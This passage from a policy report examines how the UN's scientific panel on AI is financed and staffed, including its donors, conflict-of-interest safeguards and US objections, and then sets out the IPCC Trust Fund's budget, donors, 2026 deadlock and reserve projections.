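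Guterres named no sum, budget line or donor. His answer is consistent with the cost statement of the previous August, in which the Secretariat had already included voluntary contributions in the plan. It also shows that paragraph 10 does not settle who pays for the panel. The states may have meant that the panel should cost them nothing extra, but either a donor has to pay for the work or a UN office has to give up something else to fund it. The Secretariat did not say in August which activities it would drop, although in 2024 the Secretary-General had looked for activities to drop before asking for money for the military AI report.

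The panel published its preliminary report and a thematic brief during the shortage, so a small secretariat with outside help can produce a first report quickly. It is unclear whether the arrangement can last, because staff on loan have other jobs and the offices that lend them have lost posts.

The Assembly adopted its last two yearly budgets at the end of December, so it should decide on the regular budget for 2027 within weeks. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will take over the request in paragraph 10 but may not share his confidence that funding will come.

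### The objection from the United States

The United States did not block the resolution in August 2025. Its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus but rejected what the delegate called undue influence by global bodies over AI governance. The United States also distanced itself from the text's references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

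By February 2026 the United States openly opposed the panel. It asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members and registered its "strong objection" to the panel as constituted, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

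The United Nations' account of the meeting mentions no American threat to withhold money. The objection could still affect the panel's finances, because the United States is the largest contributor to the regular budget. When a large contributor pays late, every office that depends on the budget suffers, including those that lend staff to the panel. The US government is also unlikely to contribute voluntarily to a body that it thinks should not exist in its present form.

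American opposition would matter most if the panel's supporters sought a separate budget for it. The Fifth Committee usually tries to agree by consensus, which gives a determined objector room to bargain. If the budget went to a vote in the Assembly, supporters would need two thirds of the states voting. They had far more than that in February, when 117 states voted to appoint the panel's experts, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, and the appointments cost those that did nothing. Some of the 117 might hesitate to approve money for the panel, especially if they had just agreed to abolish 2,900 positions.

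Paragraph 10 gives the panel some protection, because the panel has no large budget line that opponents could strike out. They would have to argue over staff time in several organisations instead. ITU and UNESCO also have budgets separate from the UN's regular budget. But this arrangement also leaves the panel's supporters with no such budget line to defend when an office decides it needs its staff back.

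### The review at the eighty-second session

The Assembly can change these terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325, it may decide during that review whether to continue the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue.

The co-facilitators had first made this review compulsory. In the second revision, the panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed"; from the third revision onwards, their continuation "may be considered". The change lets the Assembly skip the review, but it also makes clear that the panel might not continue. If states take no decision, the panel would presumably carry on and paragraph 10 would stay in force, since the resolution sets no end date for the panel.

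The supporters could use the review to ask for a few permanent posts or a fixed sum for meetings and translation. They would have better evidence than in August 2025, when the Secretariat could not estimate what the meetings would cost because nobody had planned them yet. By the time of the review, the panel should have published its first comprehensive report, and the Secretariat will know how many people worked on it and what the meetings cost. Opponents could use the same figures to argue for shrinking or abolishing the panel.

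Any new money would probably have to go through the rule 153 procedure, because the Secretary-General will likely have drawn up the 2028 budget before the states finish their review. A few new junior posts could also compete with a larger reorganisation. In the December 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose markedly reducing or downgrading the UN's most senior posts in the 2028 budget.

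## Who pays for and staffs the UN panel in practice

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, supported the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in its first months. In the preliminary report of July 2026, the panel's secretariat thanked them for their "financial and in-kind contributions" and listed 21 people from seven UN bodies who had also supported the work. The secretariat did not give the size of any contribution, separate the cash from the in-kind help or mention any conditions.

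### How a donation reaches the panel

Donors give under paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325, which calls for "voluntary contributions that are made public", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The only use the paragraph singles out is travel support for people from developing countries. In a draft that the United Nations (2025) posted in July 2025, negotiators gave "full transparency" as the reason for making the contributions public.

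Paragraph 11 does not bar AI companies from giving, or limit how much of the panel's money may come from one donor. It also does not specify who must publish the contributions, how soon or in how much detail. The secretariat has arguably met the requirement by publishing four names, although "full transparency", taken literally, would include the sums as well.

The UN's general financial rules fill some of these gaps. The Secretary-General may accept a voluntary contribution, in cash or in kind, if its purpose is consistent with the UN's aims. If the donor specifies a purpose, the money goes into a trust fund or a special account. The donor and the UN office that will spend the money normally sign an agreement setting out the amount, the purpose, the payment dates and the reports the donor will receive. The UN also charges for overheads such as payroll and accounting, which it calls programme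 support, usually at 13% of what the project spends. If a country gives the panel $100,000 and the gift has to cover this charge too, about $88,500 is left for the panel's work.

Donors earmark their gifts in the agreement, so an outsider would check the agreement for signs that a donor had steered the work. Audits are less useful for this because the UN's external auditors check whether the UN accounted for the money properly and followed its own rules. If Arvenia earmarked its gift for a chapter on farming and the panel wrote one, the auditors would have no reason to object.

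It is unclear which fund receives the panel's money, because the secretariat did not name one in the preliminary report. If the panel has its own fund, the accounts should eventually show how much it received and spent. If the money goes into a general fund for ODET, the panel's share could be hard to separate from the money for the office's other projects.

In-kind help can be even harder to trace. For example, under a long-standing General Assembly rule, a government that invites a UN body to meet away from its usual seat covers the extra cost, which then appears mainly in that government's national accounts.

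### The four donors

In thanking the panel's donors, the secretariat wrote that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". This statement fits the August 2025 cost estimate, which left donors to pay for the members' travel. It also suggests that the "existing resources" in paragraph 10 were not enough even for a preliminary report.

Spain's contribution is the easiest to trace. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Spain offered to host their first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel met in Madrid in April. Spain presumably paid for the venue and may also have paid for flights and hotels.

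Bengio described the Madrid meeting to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. Members discussed the report's structure and scope, with less than three months left before the deadline. They then formed a small editorial group to take urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each of the panel's seven working groups.

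Bengio told the delegates that more such meetings would be vital and asked them to keep paying for them. Earlier in the same speech, he had described the panel as independent of any company, government or institution, including the UN. It is proper for a scientist to ask governments for travel money, but the panel's secretariat has two people for fundraising and logistics, and leaving all such requests to them would make it easier to keep the scientists at a distance from donors.

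The Omidyar Network Fund is the only private donor on the list. It is part of the Omidyar Network, a US philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, set up. No technology company is on the list, although Guterres (2026), in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, urged industry, states and civil society to contribute to the panel's work. He did not mention money, and a company could also contribute data or expert advice.

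Nothing in the list of members suggests that the donor governments bought seats. Four of the 40 members are nationals of the three donor countries: two Germans, one Japanese and one Spaniard. China and the United States, which are not listed as donors, also have two each, the most that the UN allows. The United States voted against appointing the panel.

A year with one meeting and three drafters would cost the panel roughly $400,000 to $800,000, based on assumptions rather than UN figures. If flights, hotels and allowances for the Madrid meeting cost $2,500 to $5,000 for each of the 40 members, the total was $100,000 to $200,000, though some members may have joined online. The panel's three drafters would add $300,000 to $600,000 if they worked full time and each cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even the low end of the combined estimate is four times the $100,000 that the Secretariat gave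 as its upper estimate for the activities it could price in 2025.

These sums are small for a government or a large foundation, so the panel could probably replace any one of its four donors. It would struggle if several left at once, or if a donor withdrew a few weeks before a meeting it had promised to host.

### A mostly borrowed secretariat

The secretariat that helped with the preliminary report drew more than half its people from outside ODET.

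| Task | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the secretariat | 1 | ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

The head is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who runs ODET. Like the Report's list of 14 staff, this list does not show how much time each person gave. Gill has a whole office to run, and a rapporteur may have attended only one working group's weekly calls. Three other parts of the UN Secretariat also helped but have no one on the list. They handle conferences, public communications, and maps and other geographic data.

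The organisations that lent the rapporteurs presumably kept paying their salaries, but the secretariat does not count these organisations as donors. The list of four donors therefore understates how many organisations support the panel, and it leaves out some indirect private money. ITU, for instance, collects membership fees from companies as well as contributions from states, so technology companies already pay a very small part of the cost of two rapporteurs.

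Tony Oweke, a former negotiator writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that many governments did not want ODET to run the secretariat and wanted to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. Those bodies compete for a shrinking pool of donations, and Oweke says they also fight over mandates and lobby governments to favour their own. The governments meant to limit all these bodies to administrative and logistical help.

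ODET coordinates the work, and the other bodies lend people to it. The secretariat's role is somewhat wider than Oweke's account suggests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes that role in its FAQ as logistical and administrative support, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The panel has to ask for the substantive help, which gives it some protection. But its 40 members have other jobs and a deadline less than five months away, so they are likely to ask for a lot.

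The rapporteurs may also have influence, though less obviously than the drafters. If their job is to record what a working group discussed, their record may become the starting point for the next draft. Even in good faith, a rapporteur from UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI, may be more likely than one from ITU to record a discussion of that recommendation. It helps that the rapporteurs come from five employers and that no single UN body supplies most of them.

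The three drafters work for the UN University, a research and training institution that receives nothing from the UN's regular budget and relies on donations and income from its endowment. Either the university paid the drafters from those funds or the panel's donors paid them. It would be useful to know which, because drafters can influence what the text says.

The panel explains in a footnote to the staff list that the drafters report to it on the content and language of their writing, and to the university on administrative matters. They must also meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they produce as part of the secretariat. ODET can therefore presumably see drafts, but it should not be able to tell the drafters to change them.

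The footnote partly answers the UK delegate's question to the co-chairs at the June briefing about how members and non-members divided the drafting. In the replies recorded by UN Transcripts, Ressa said that the drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording or add evidence. Neither co-chair explained how much of the first draft came from the three drafters. Their share matters because someone who writes the first version, rather than only polishing other people's paragraphs, influences the findings by deciding which studies the members see in the text and which they would have to add themselves.

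### Do the donors have influence?

Three weeks after the Assembly created the panel, and before there was a list of donors, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that ODET would apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms. Some experts feared that this would expose the panel and the Dialogue to political and corporate influence, and doubted that such funding could last.

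The first list of donors includes no technology firms, which is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only contributions to the panel and not to ODET's other work. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, says that the office has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, and it calls for clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money. If a company paid for one of ODET's other projects, it would not necessarily appear on the panel's list, even though the same officials might work on both. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A list of ODET's own donors, with amounts, would show more clearly whether companies fund the office.

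A week after the preliminary report came out, researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden argued that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They objected that the panel had published no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests, and had not separated cash from in-kind support. They added that this was "not evidence of capture", but found it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI power should depend on three rich governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth.

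The critics and their publisher disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection weakens the argument, since anyone can check that the donor page contains no figures.

Germany and Spain, two of the donors, belong to the European Union and might have liked the panel to present the EU's AI Act as a model. But Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel dwelt on untested governance frameworks when it could have built on existing instruments such as the AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation. If they are right, neither these two donors nor UNESCO, which lent the most rapporteurs, got favourable treatment for its own rules. This is weak evidence of independence, because a government might care more about which risks the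 panel covers, or only want credit for supporting it.

The same critics also ask why the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt. The panel might reply that these risks deserve the space, and later events, such as the incident at OpenAI that became the subject of its first thematic brief, partly support that reply. Either way, the members are a likelier source of the emphasis than the donors, because the members chose the topics and no one has shown that a donor saw a draft.

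### Ties between members and AI companies

Members' own ties to the industry are better documented than any influence from donors. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. He adds that employees of some of these companies have accused their employers of suppressing unfavourable research. His count leaves out companies in other countries and looser ties such as consulting fees, shares and research grants. The UN deliberately included the private sector among the backgrounds it drew members from, according to its *Panel Members* page. People who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not, so a panel without such people would be more independent but perhaps less well informed.

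Ties to governments raise similar questions. Digital Watch reported that Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia over a potential conflict of interest. An expert whose employer depends on a government may find it hard to set aside that government's views, even when serving in a personal capacity.

In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times widened the dispute to the people who finance AI companies. Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet revealed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a funder could either give money to the panel itself or support a member's employer, institute or research.

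A direct gift to the panel would appear on the donor list, and the only private donor on the July list is the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues point to a fortune made in technology, which is different from a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Support for a member's institute would not appear on the list, because the money never reaches the panel. Many members probably have some tie of this kind, since industry pays for much AI research and many people who got rich from technology also give to universities and non-profit organisations.

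Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not they act on it, so acknowledging conflicts does not mean admitting that anyone distorted the findings. The panel's disclosure rule assumes that some members will have conflicts. Readers need to know how serious each conflict is and what the panel did about it, and they can't learn either from the word "conflicts" alone.

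One publicly known link between a donor and a member predates the panel. The Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the Philippine news site that Ressa co-founded, in 2015 and donated the investment to Rappler's managers in 2018. That was eight years before Ressa became co-chair, and Ressa's long record of criticising technology companies does not suggest a wish to please them. Still, readers should be able to find such links in a register of interests published by the panel.

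### What the safeguards cover

The main safeguard against members' conflicts of interest is their duty to disclose them, which has become stricter. In the June 2025 draft posted by the United Nations (2025), negotiators only encouraged candidates to disclose actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

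At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel managed these conflicts, given how many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The delegate also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions. Germany and Spain, both EU members, were in effect questioning the independence of a body they helped to fund. Ressa replied, according to UN Transcripts, that members update their disclosures continually and openly discuss any concerns about undue influence among themselves. The panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

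That openness does not extend to the public. Members who know who employs a colleague can discount the colleague's argument, but readers cannot, and they have no way to find out whether an employee of an AI company worked on a passage about that company. Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside.

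The IPCC's member governments decide its policy on conflicts of interest. The General Assembly left the UN panel without rules of procedure, so, as Oweke points out, the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them. This keeps governments out, as many states wanted, but it also means that the panel's leaders judge conflicts that may include their own. Bengio, for instance, is co-president of LawZero and chairs the Report.

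The UN classes panel members as experts on mission, a status for people who work for it without being staff. Each member has declared that they will not seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. This covers a minister telling a member to delete a paragraph, or an employer asking for a kinder description of its product. A salary, a grant or the hope of one can still influence a member without anyone giving an instruction. The UN Charter places a similar duty on UN staff, including those who raise money for the panel.

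The way the panel reaches agreement limits what any one member can do. In Madrid the members decided that each of them would review the finished report and could have any disagreement stated at the end. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option, and that nobody could have vetoed the majority's view. Tucker and colleagues criticised the preliminary report for not explaining how the panel settles disagreements. It would have been better to print the procedure there than to leave it in the transcript of a briefing.

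The procedure is better at preventing a veto than at preventing members from weakening the findings. Ressa told delegates that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and described the report as the minimum of the panel's concern. Four members from technology companies could not block a finding alone. But they could ask for more evidence or milder wording, as any member can, and colleagues in a hurry might give way. A member with the opposite bias could do the same. Without minutes or earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether a sentence is cautious because the evidence was limited or because members were tired of arguing.

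The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This rule settles one of the doubts raised by Tucker and colleagues, who found it unclear whether states could filter the text as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. It denies governments a chance to change the findings at the end of the process, when they would otherwise be best placed to do so. Donors and UN bodies could still try to influence earlier stages, such as the choice of topics.

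Most of these safeguards apply to members and staff. The limits on access should keep donors away from drafts, but otherwise the main rule for donors is that their contributions must be public. If OpenAI offered to pay for the panel's next meeting, paragraph 11 would allow the gift as long as the panel disclosed it. The secretariat would not have to refuse the money under that paragraph or under the members' duty to disclose their interests, even though the panel has already written about OpenAI.

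## How the IPCC is financed

Governments, the European Union and UN bodies have provided more than 99.9% of contributions to the IPCC's Trust Fund since 1989, and no company has contributed, according to a donor list that the IPCC (2025) attached to its budget proposal for an October 2025 session in Lima. Support from the fund's donors has weakened. In 2025, the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs (CHF) and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million, according to the IPCC's preliminary accounts.

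The IPCC's parent bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and several host governments also support it outside the fund by paying for staff, offices and meeting halls.

### What the Trust Fund buys

Much of the money goes on travel. The secretariat budgets CHF 4,000 for each journey by a government representative or author from a developing country or an economy in transition, and adds 17% of the travel bill as a contingency for meeting costs. Working Group II, which assesses the impacts of climate change, planned a meeting of its authors in 2026 with 130 such journeys. The budget for that meeting is CHF 608,400, made up of CHF 520,000 for travel and CHF 88,400 for the contingency. For a four-day session of the member governments, the secretariat budgets CHF 760,000, which covers 120 journeys and another CHF 70,000 a day.

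Richer countries pay for their own people. The IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) records that the fund helped 18 of the 62 participants travel to a February 2026 meeting of the Bureau, the elected scientists who lead the IPCC's work.

The table shows the budget, in millions of Swiss francs, that the secretariat presented to governments in Lima. The figures for 2027 and 2028 were forecasts.

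| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions of governments and the Bureau | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Meetings of authors and experts | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Other spending | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Secretariat | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 10.4 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

The authors meet most often in 2026 and 2027, so those years cost the most. "Other spending" includes editing, translation, outreach and software for national greenhouse gas inventories. The secretariat costs about CHF 3.2 million a year, mostly in salaries, whether or not a report comes out. If contributions stay at their 2025 level, paying the secretariat leaves about CHF 600,000 for everything else, about the cost of that one Working Group II meeting.

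The IPCC usually spends less than it budgets, so its budget is better read as a limit on spending than as a forecast. In 2025 it spent about two thirds of its CHF 10.4 million budget. It had moved some workshops to 2026, and hosts often cover costs that the secretariat had budgeted for. China, for example, provided the facilities for a session in Hangzhou in February 2025. By the end of June that session had cost the fund CHF 625,000, against a budget of CHF 830,000.

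### Help from parent bodies and host governments

WMO pays the salary of the IPCC's secretary, and UNEP pays the deputy secretary. WMO also houses the secretariat in Geneva and handles part of its administration. Under the 2026 budget proposal, the Trust Fund would pay CHF 300,000 a year for some of these administrative services, which WMO had provided in kind. That is more than double the CHF 125,000 in cash that WMO gave the fund in the first half of 2025.

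The fund also set aside CHF 270,000 in 2025 for the IPCC's Data Distribution Centre, which Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States host. The secretariat called this support exceptional and planned to stop it from 2026. A body that relies on in-kind help can save a lot of money, but it may have to find cash at short notice when a host wants to do less.

The technical support units are the largest form of in-kind help. In the first half of 2025, the IPCC listed units in France and China for Working Group I, in the Netherlands and Singapore for Working Group II, and in the United States and Malaysia for Working Group III. Japan and Pakistan hosted units for the task force that develops methods for national greenhouse gas inventories.

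Most hosts pay their units directly, but Japan's money passes through the IPCC's accounts, so the amount is public, although the Trust Fund no longer counts it as income. Japan paid CHF 990,930 for its unit in 2024, and between CHF 980,850 and CHF 1.4 million in each of the ten years before. If the units in France, the Netherlands and the United States cost about as much, the four richer hosts would together have spent roughly CHF 4 million a year, slightly more than all donors gave the Trust Fund in 2025. This estimate is rough because Japan's unit works on inventories, while the other three help write assessments.

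Units in developing countries may need outside money. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States made earmarked contributions for the Malaysian unit, and the revised 2025 budget included CHF 904,508 to pass on to the unit. This money makes the fund's budget look larger, but the IPCC can't use it for flights or salaries in Geneva.

### Who gives

By June 2025, 62 of the IPCC's 195 member countries, fewer than a third, had given cash to the Trust Fund at least once. Twenty-six countries gave in 2024, along with the European Union, UNEP and the secretariat of the UN climate convention. Contributions that year totaled CHF 5.3 million, nearly half of it from the United States, France and Norway.

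| Donor | Total since 1989 (CHF) | Share of all contributions | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 million | 30% | 27% |
| European Union | 12.6 million | 7% | 1% |
| UN climate convention | 12.5 million | 7% | 4% |
| Germany | 12.1 million | 7% | 6% |
| France | 11.3 million | 6% | 12% |
| Norway | 9.7 million | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 million | 4% | 2% |

These shares leave out in-kind help and the money for Japan's unit, which would put Japan second.

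El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026), a Spanish news article, describes the fund's donors as states and other authorised contributors. A few foundations have given small sums. The Rockefeller Foundation gave CHF 68,000 before 2010, and the Trottier Family Foundation gave CHF 21,582 for the data centre in April 2025. One individual, T. Novak, gave CHF 50 in 2018.

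Single-year totals can mislead because the IPCC often records a multi-year pledge in the year the donor announces it. The 2018 total of CHF 13.8 million, for example, includes CHF 4.7 million that France paid in four instalments from 2019 to 2022.

### The loss of American money

The United States gave between CHF 1.9 million and 2.1 million a year from 2010 to 2016. In 2012, this was almost half of all contributions. In 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first presidency, it gave nothing. It gave less than CHF 0.4 million in each of the next two years. Its contributions then rose gradually, reaching CHF 1.4 million in 2024.

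Other donors more than made up for the first cut. France and Denmark made large pledges in 2018, and the European Union gave CHF 1.8 million in 2022 and CHF 3.1 million in 2023. Contributions averaged CHF 7.8 million a year from 2018 to 2023, compared with CHF 5.1 million from 2010 to 2016. Meetings also moved online for a time during the COVID-19 pandemic, which saved money on travel. The fund probably built up much of its present reserve in those years.

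The latest decline began before the United States stopped paying again. Contributions fell by CHF 3.5 million between 2023 and 2024, while American payments rose slightly. Most of the fall came from the European Union, whose contribution dropped to about CHF 40,000, although the timing of its pledges may exaggerate the change.

Contributions fell by another CHF 1.5 million in 2025, close to what the United States had given the year before. The United States had paid nothing by the end of June 2025. In March 2026, Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the budget as under significant pressure following the US withdrawal. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reported that the Trust Fund had lost roughly 30% of its value and named the loss of American funding as one cause.

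The IPCC's documents are less clear about what happened to the American support unit. The secretariat still listed the United States as a host for Working Group III in the first half of 2025, and thanked it for supporting a unit that October. The same list includes a German unit for the working group, but does not explain how the American and German units divided the work with Malaysia. The United States also helped pay for the Malaysian unit through contributions for 2023 and 2024. If the American unit closed, these other hosts or the Trust Fund would have to take on its work, and the fund's accounts would show only the part the fund took on.

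### How governments approve the budget

According to an archived version of the IPCC's financial procedures, the secretary prepares the budget and sends it to governments at least 60 days before the session that will consider it. Governments usually settle the budget at the year's second session. They revise the current year's figures, adopt the next year's and take note of forecasts for the two years after that.

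The IPCC's member governments try to decide by consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks, counted 89 member countries at the session in Lima. A few determined governments can hold up a budget that all the others accept, even if those few have paid little towards it.

This happened in 2026 because governments had not agreed on when the three working groups should publish their parts of the seventh assessment. Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three by 2028. The findings would then be ready for that year's global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted this schedule, arguing that the work needed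 more time to be rigorous and to include more countries.

The timetable for the reports affects the budget because it determines which meetings take place in which year. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), governments met in Addis Ababa in October and narrowed seven possible timetables to four. The fastest would finish the three reports in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. The governments could not agree on one of the four, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without a timetable or a 2027 budget.

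At this point the IPCC had money but was about to lose permission to spend it. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, wrote that without an agreed budget the secretariat "is not allowed to use the money it has" for everyday work or meetings. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes Lambert and reports that Skea spoke of a financial "precipice" and called the situation "existential".

An indicative budget may have been a way around the problem. The IPCC had run on one in both this assessment cycle and the previous one, according to its report on an executive committee meeting early in the year (IPCC, 2026). But the secretary pointed out that those cases had not involved a dispute over the schedule. Governments that objected to the meetings in a forecast would have had little reason to let the secretariat spend according to it.

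The governments met again online from 1 to 3 December and reached a deal early the next morning. They approved a revised budget of about CHF 11.3 million for 2026 and about CHF 9.4 million for 2027, according to El Folio. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* gives the budget as $11.7 million, which matches the 2027 figure if a franc is worth about $1.24. The governments left some authors' meetings and the preparations for the synthesis report unapproved. They postponed the decision on dates to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027.

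In its press release, the IPCC said it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, calling the release "optimistic" and even "misleading". Vautard accepted that the work could continue, but only under very difficult conditions. Skea also described the deal as a "severe compromise", so the press release is probably too optimistic.

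The five countries that resisted the earlier schedule have together given the Trust Fund about CHF 630,000 since 1989, or 0.4% of all contributions. India has given nothing, and Saudi Arabia gave all of its CHF 16,500 before 2010. China has also helped by hosting a session and a support unit and by lending the secretariat a junior officer. So the largest donors to the IPCC have not been able to dictate its budget. This protects poorer countries, which have a say regardless of what they can pay, but it also lets a government block spending while contributing almost nothing.

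### How long the reserve could last

The fund began 2026 with CHF 14.7 million, after spending CHF 3.1 million more than it received in 2025. If that gap stayed the same each year, the cash would last about 4.7 years, until the autumn of 2030.

But spending was low in 2025, and the gap will probably grow while the authors are meeting more often. If contributions stayed at CHF 3.8 million a year and the IPCC spent the whole CHF 12.1 million in the Lima budget for 2026, the fund would lose CHF 8.3 million that year and have CHF 6.4 million left. Spending the CHF 12.5 million forecast for 2027 would use up the rest by about the end of September 2027, so the reserve would last only 1.7 years.

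The next table compares this result with others, in millions of Swiss francs. It assumes contributions of CHF 3.8 million a year throughout.

| Spending | Cash at end of 2026 | Cash at end of 2027 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | 11.6 | 8.5 | Autumn 2030 |
| Lima budget and forecast, in full | 6.4 | None | Autumn 2027 |
| December 2026 budgets, in full | 7.2 | 1.6 | Spring 2028 |
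| Secretariat's "business as usual" | 9.7 | 3.7 | End of 2028 |

The third row uses the Lima forecast for 2028 because governments have not approved a newer one. If the IPCC keeps to its original plans, the last row is the most realistic of the four, because the secretariat took into account that the IPCC usually spends less than it budgets. The secretariat expected spending of CHF 8.8 million in 2026 and CHF 9.8 million in 2027, about three quarters of the budgeted sums.

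The December deal gives the IPCC more time. If it spends three quarters of the two budgets governments have approved, it will have almost CHF 7 million left at the end of 2027. The balance could be lower, because governments may add the postponed meetings in March.

The IPCC secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million to pay for an orderly closure if the money ever runs out, which leaves CHF 9.7 million to use. In its "business as usual" projection, the cash falls below CHF 5 million in the second half of 2027.

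Contributions in 2026 may turn out somewhat higher than in 2025. In June, PINA, a Pacific news service, reported an IPCC warning that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived. That is about CHF 2.3 million if governments approved the sum proposed in Lima. A year earlier, the fund had received CHF 1.2 million by the end of June, or 11% of the budget, and more than two thirds of the year's money came in the second half. The low share in June 2026 therefore partly reflects when contributions usually arrive, but the remaining 81% is unlikely to arrive in full.

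Shortly after the March session in Bangkok, IPCC chair Skea told Inside Climate News that the panel should have enough money to complete the current reports, through 2029. Skea saw risks in the worst cases but felt no "existential angst". But the secretariat had concluded in its paper for that session that the IPCC could not be sure of completing the cycle without more contributions, lower spending or both.

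The two views are compatible if Skea was assuming that governments would cut costs or give more. The figures do not support Skea's statement if contributions stay at their current level and the original plans go ahead. When Skea used the word "existential" in December, the emergency was the lack of a budget, so the word is not evidence that the cash had run down faster than expected.

Others have warned about both problems. At the Bangkok session, UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, pointed out that spending exceeded contributions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In November, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported on an open letter in which scientists working on the new reports warned of a funding shortage and raised concerns about the timetable. They are right that money could run short before the last reports are out, but under the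 December budgets the reserve should last at least through 2027.

### Cutting costs and finding money

By 2026, the secretariat had already made small savings by reducing staff travel, planning meetings back to back and leaving a junior post vacant. It also found outside money for the IPCC's pavilions at the yearly UN climate conferences. For the Bangkok session, the IPCC set out two larger packages of cuts.

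Under "significant" cuts, most meetings would move online from 2027, except government sessions, one Bureau meeting a year and a few important author meetings. The secretariat would translate only the summaries and glossaries of the new reports. Under "severe" cuts, every meeting would be online, as during the pandemic, and the IPCC would not edit, translate or print any of the new reports. The WMO's charge of CHF 300,000 a year would stay the same either way.

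This table shows how much money the IPCC would need for 2026 to 2029 at each level of spending.

| Spending level | Total spending, 2026–2029 | Yearly contributions that would match spending | Yearly contributions that would leave CHF 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | CHF 32.9 million | CHF 8.2 million | CHF 5.8 million |
| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2 million | CHF 6.6 million | CHF 4.1 million |
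| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4 million | CHF 4.4 million | CHF 1.9 million |

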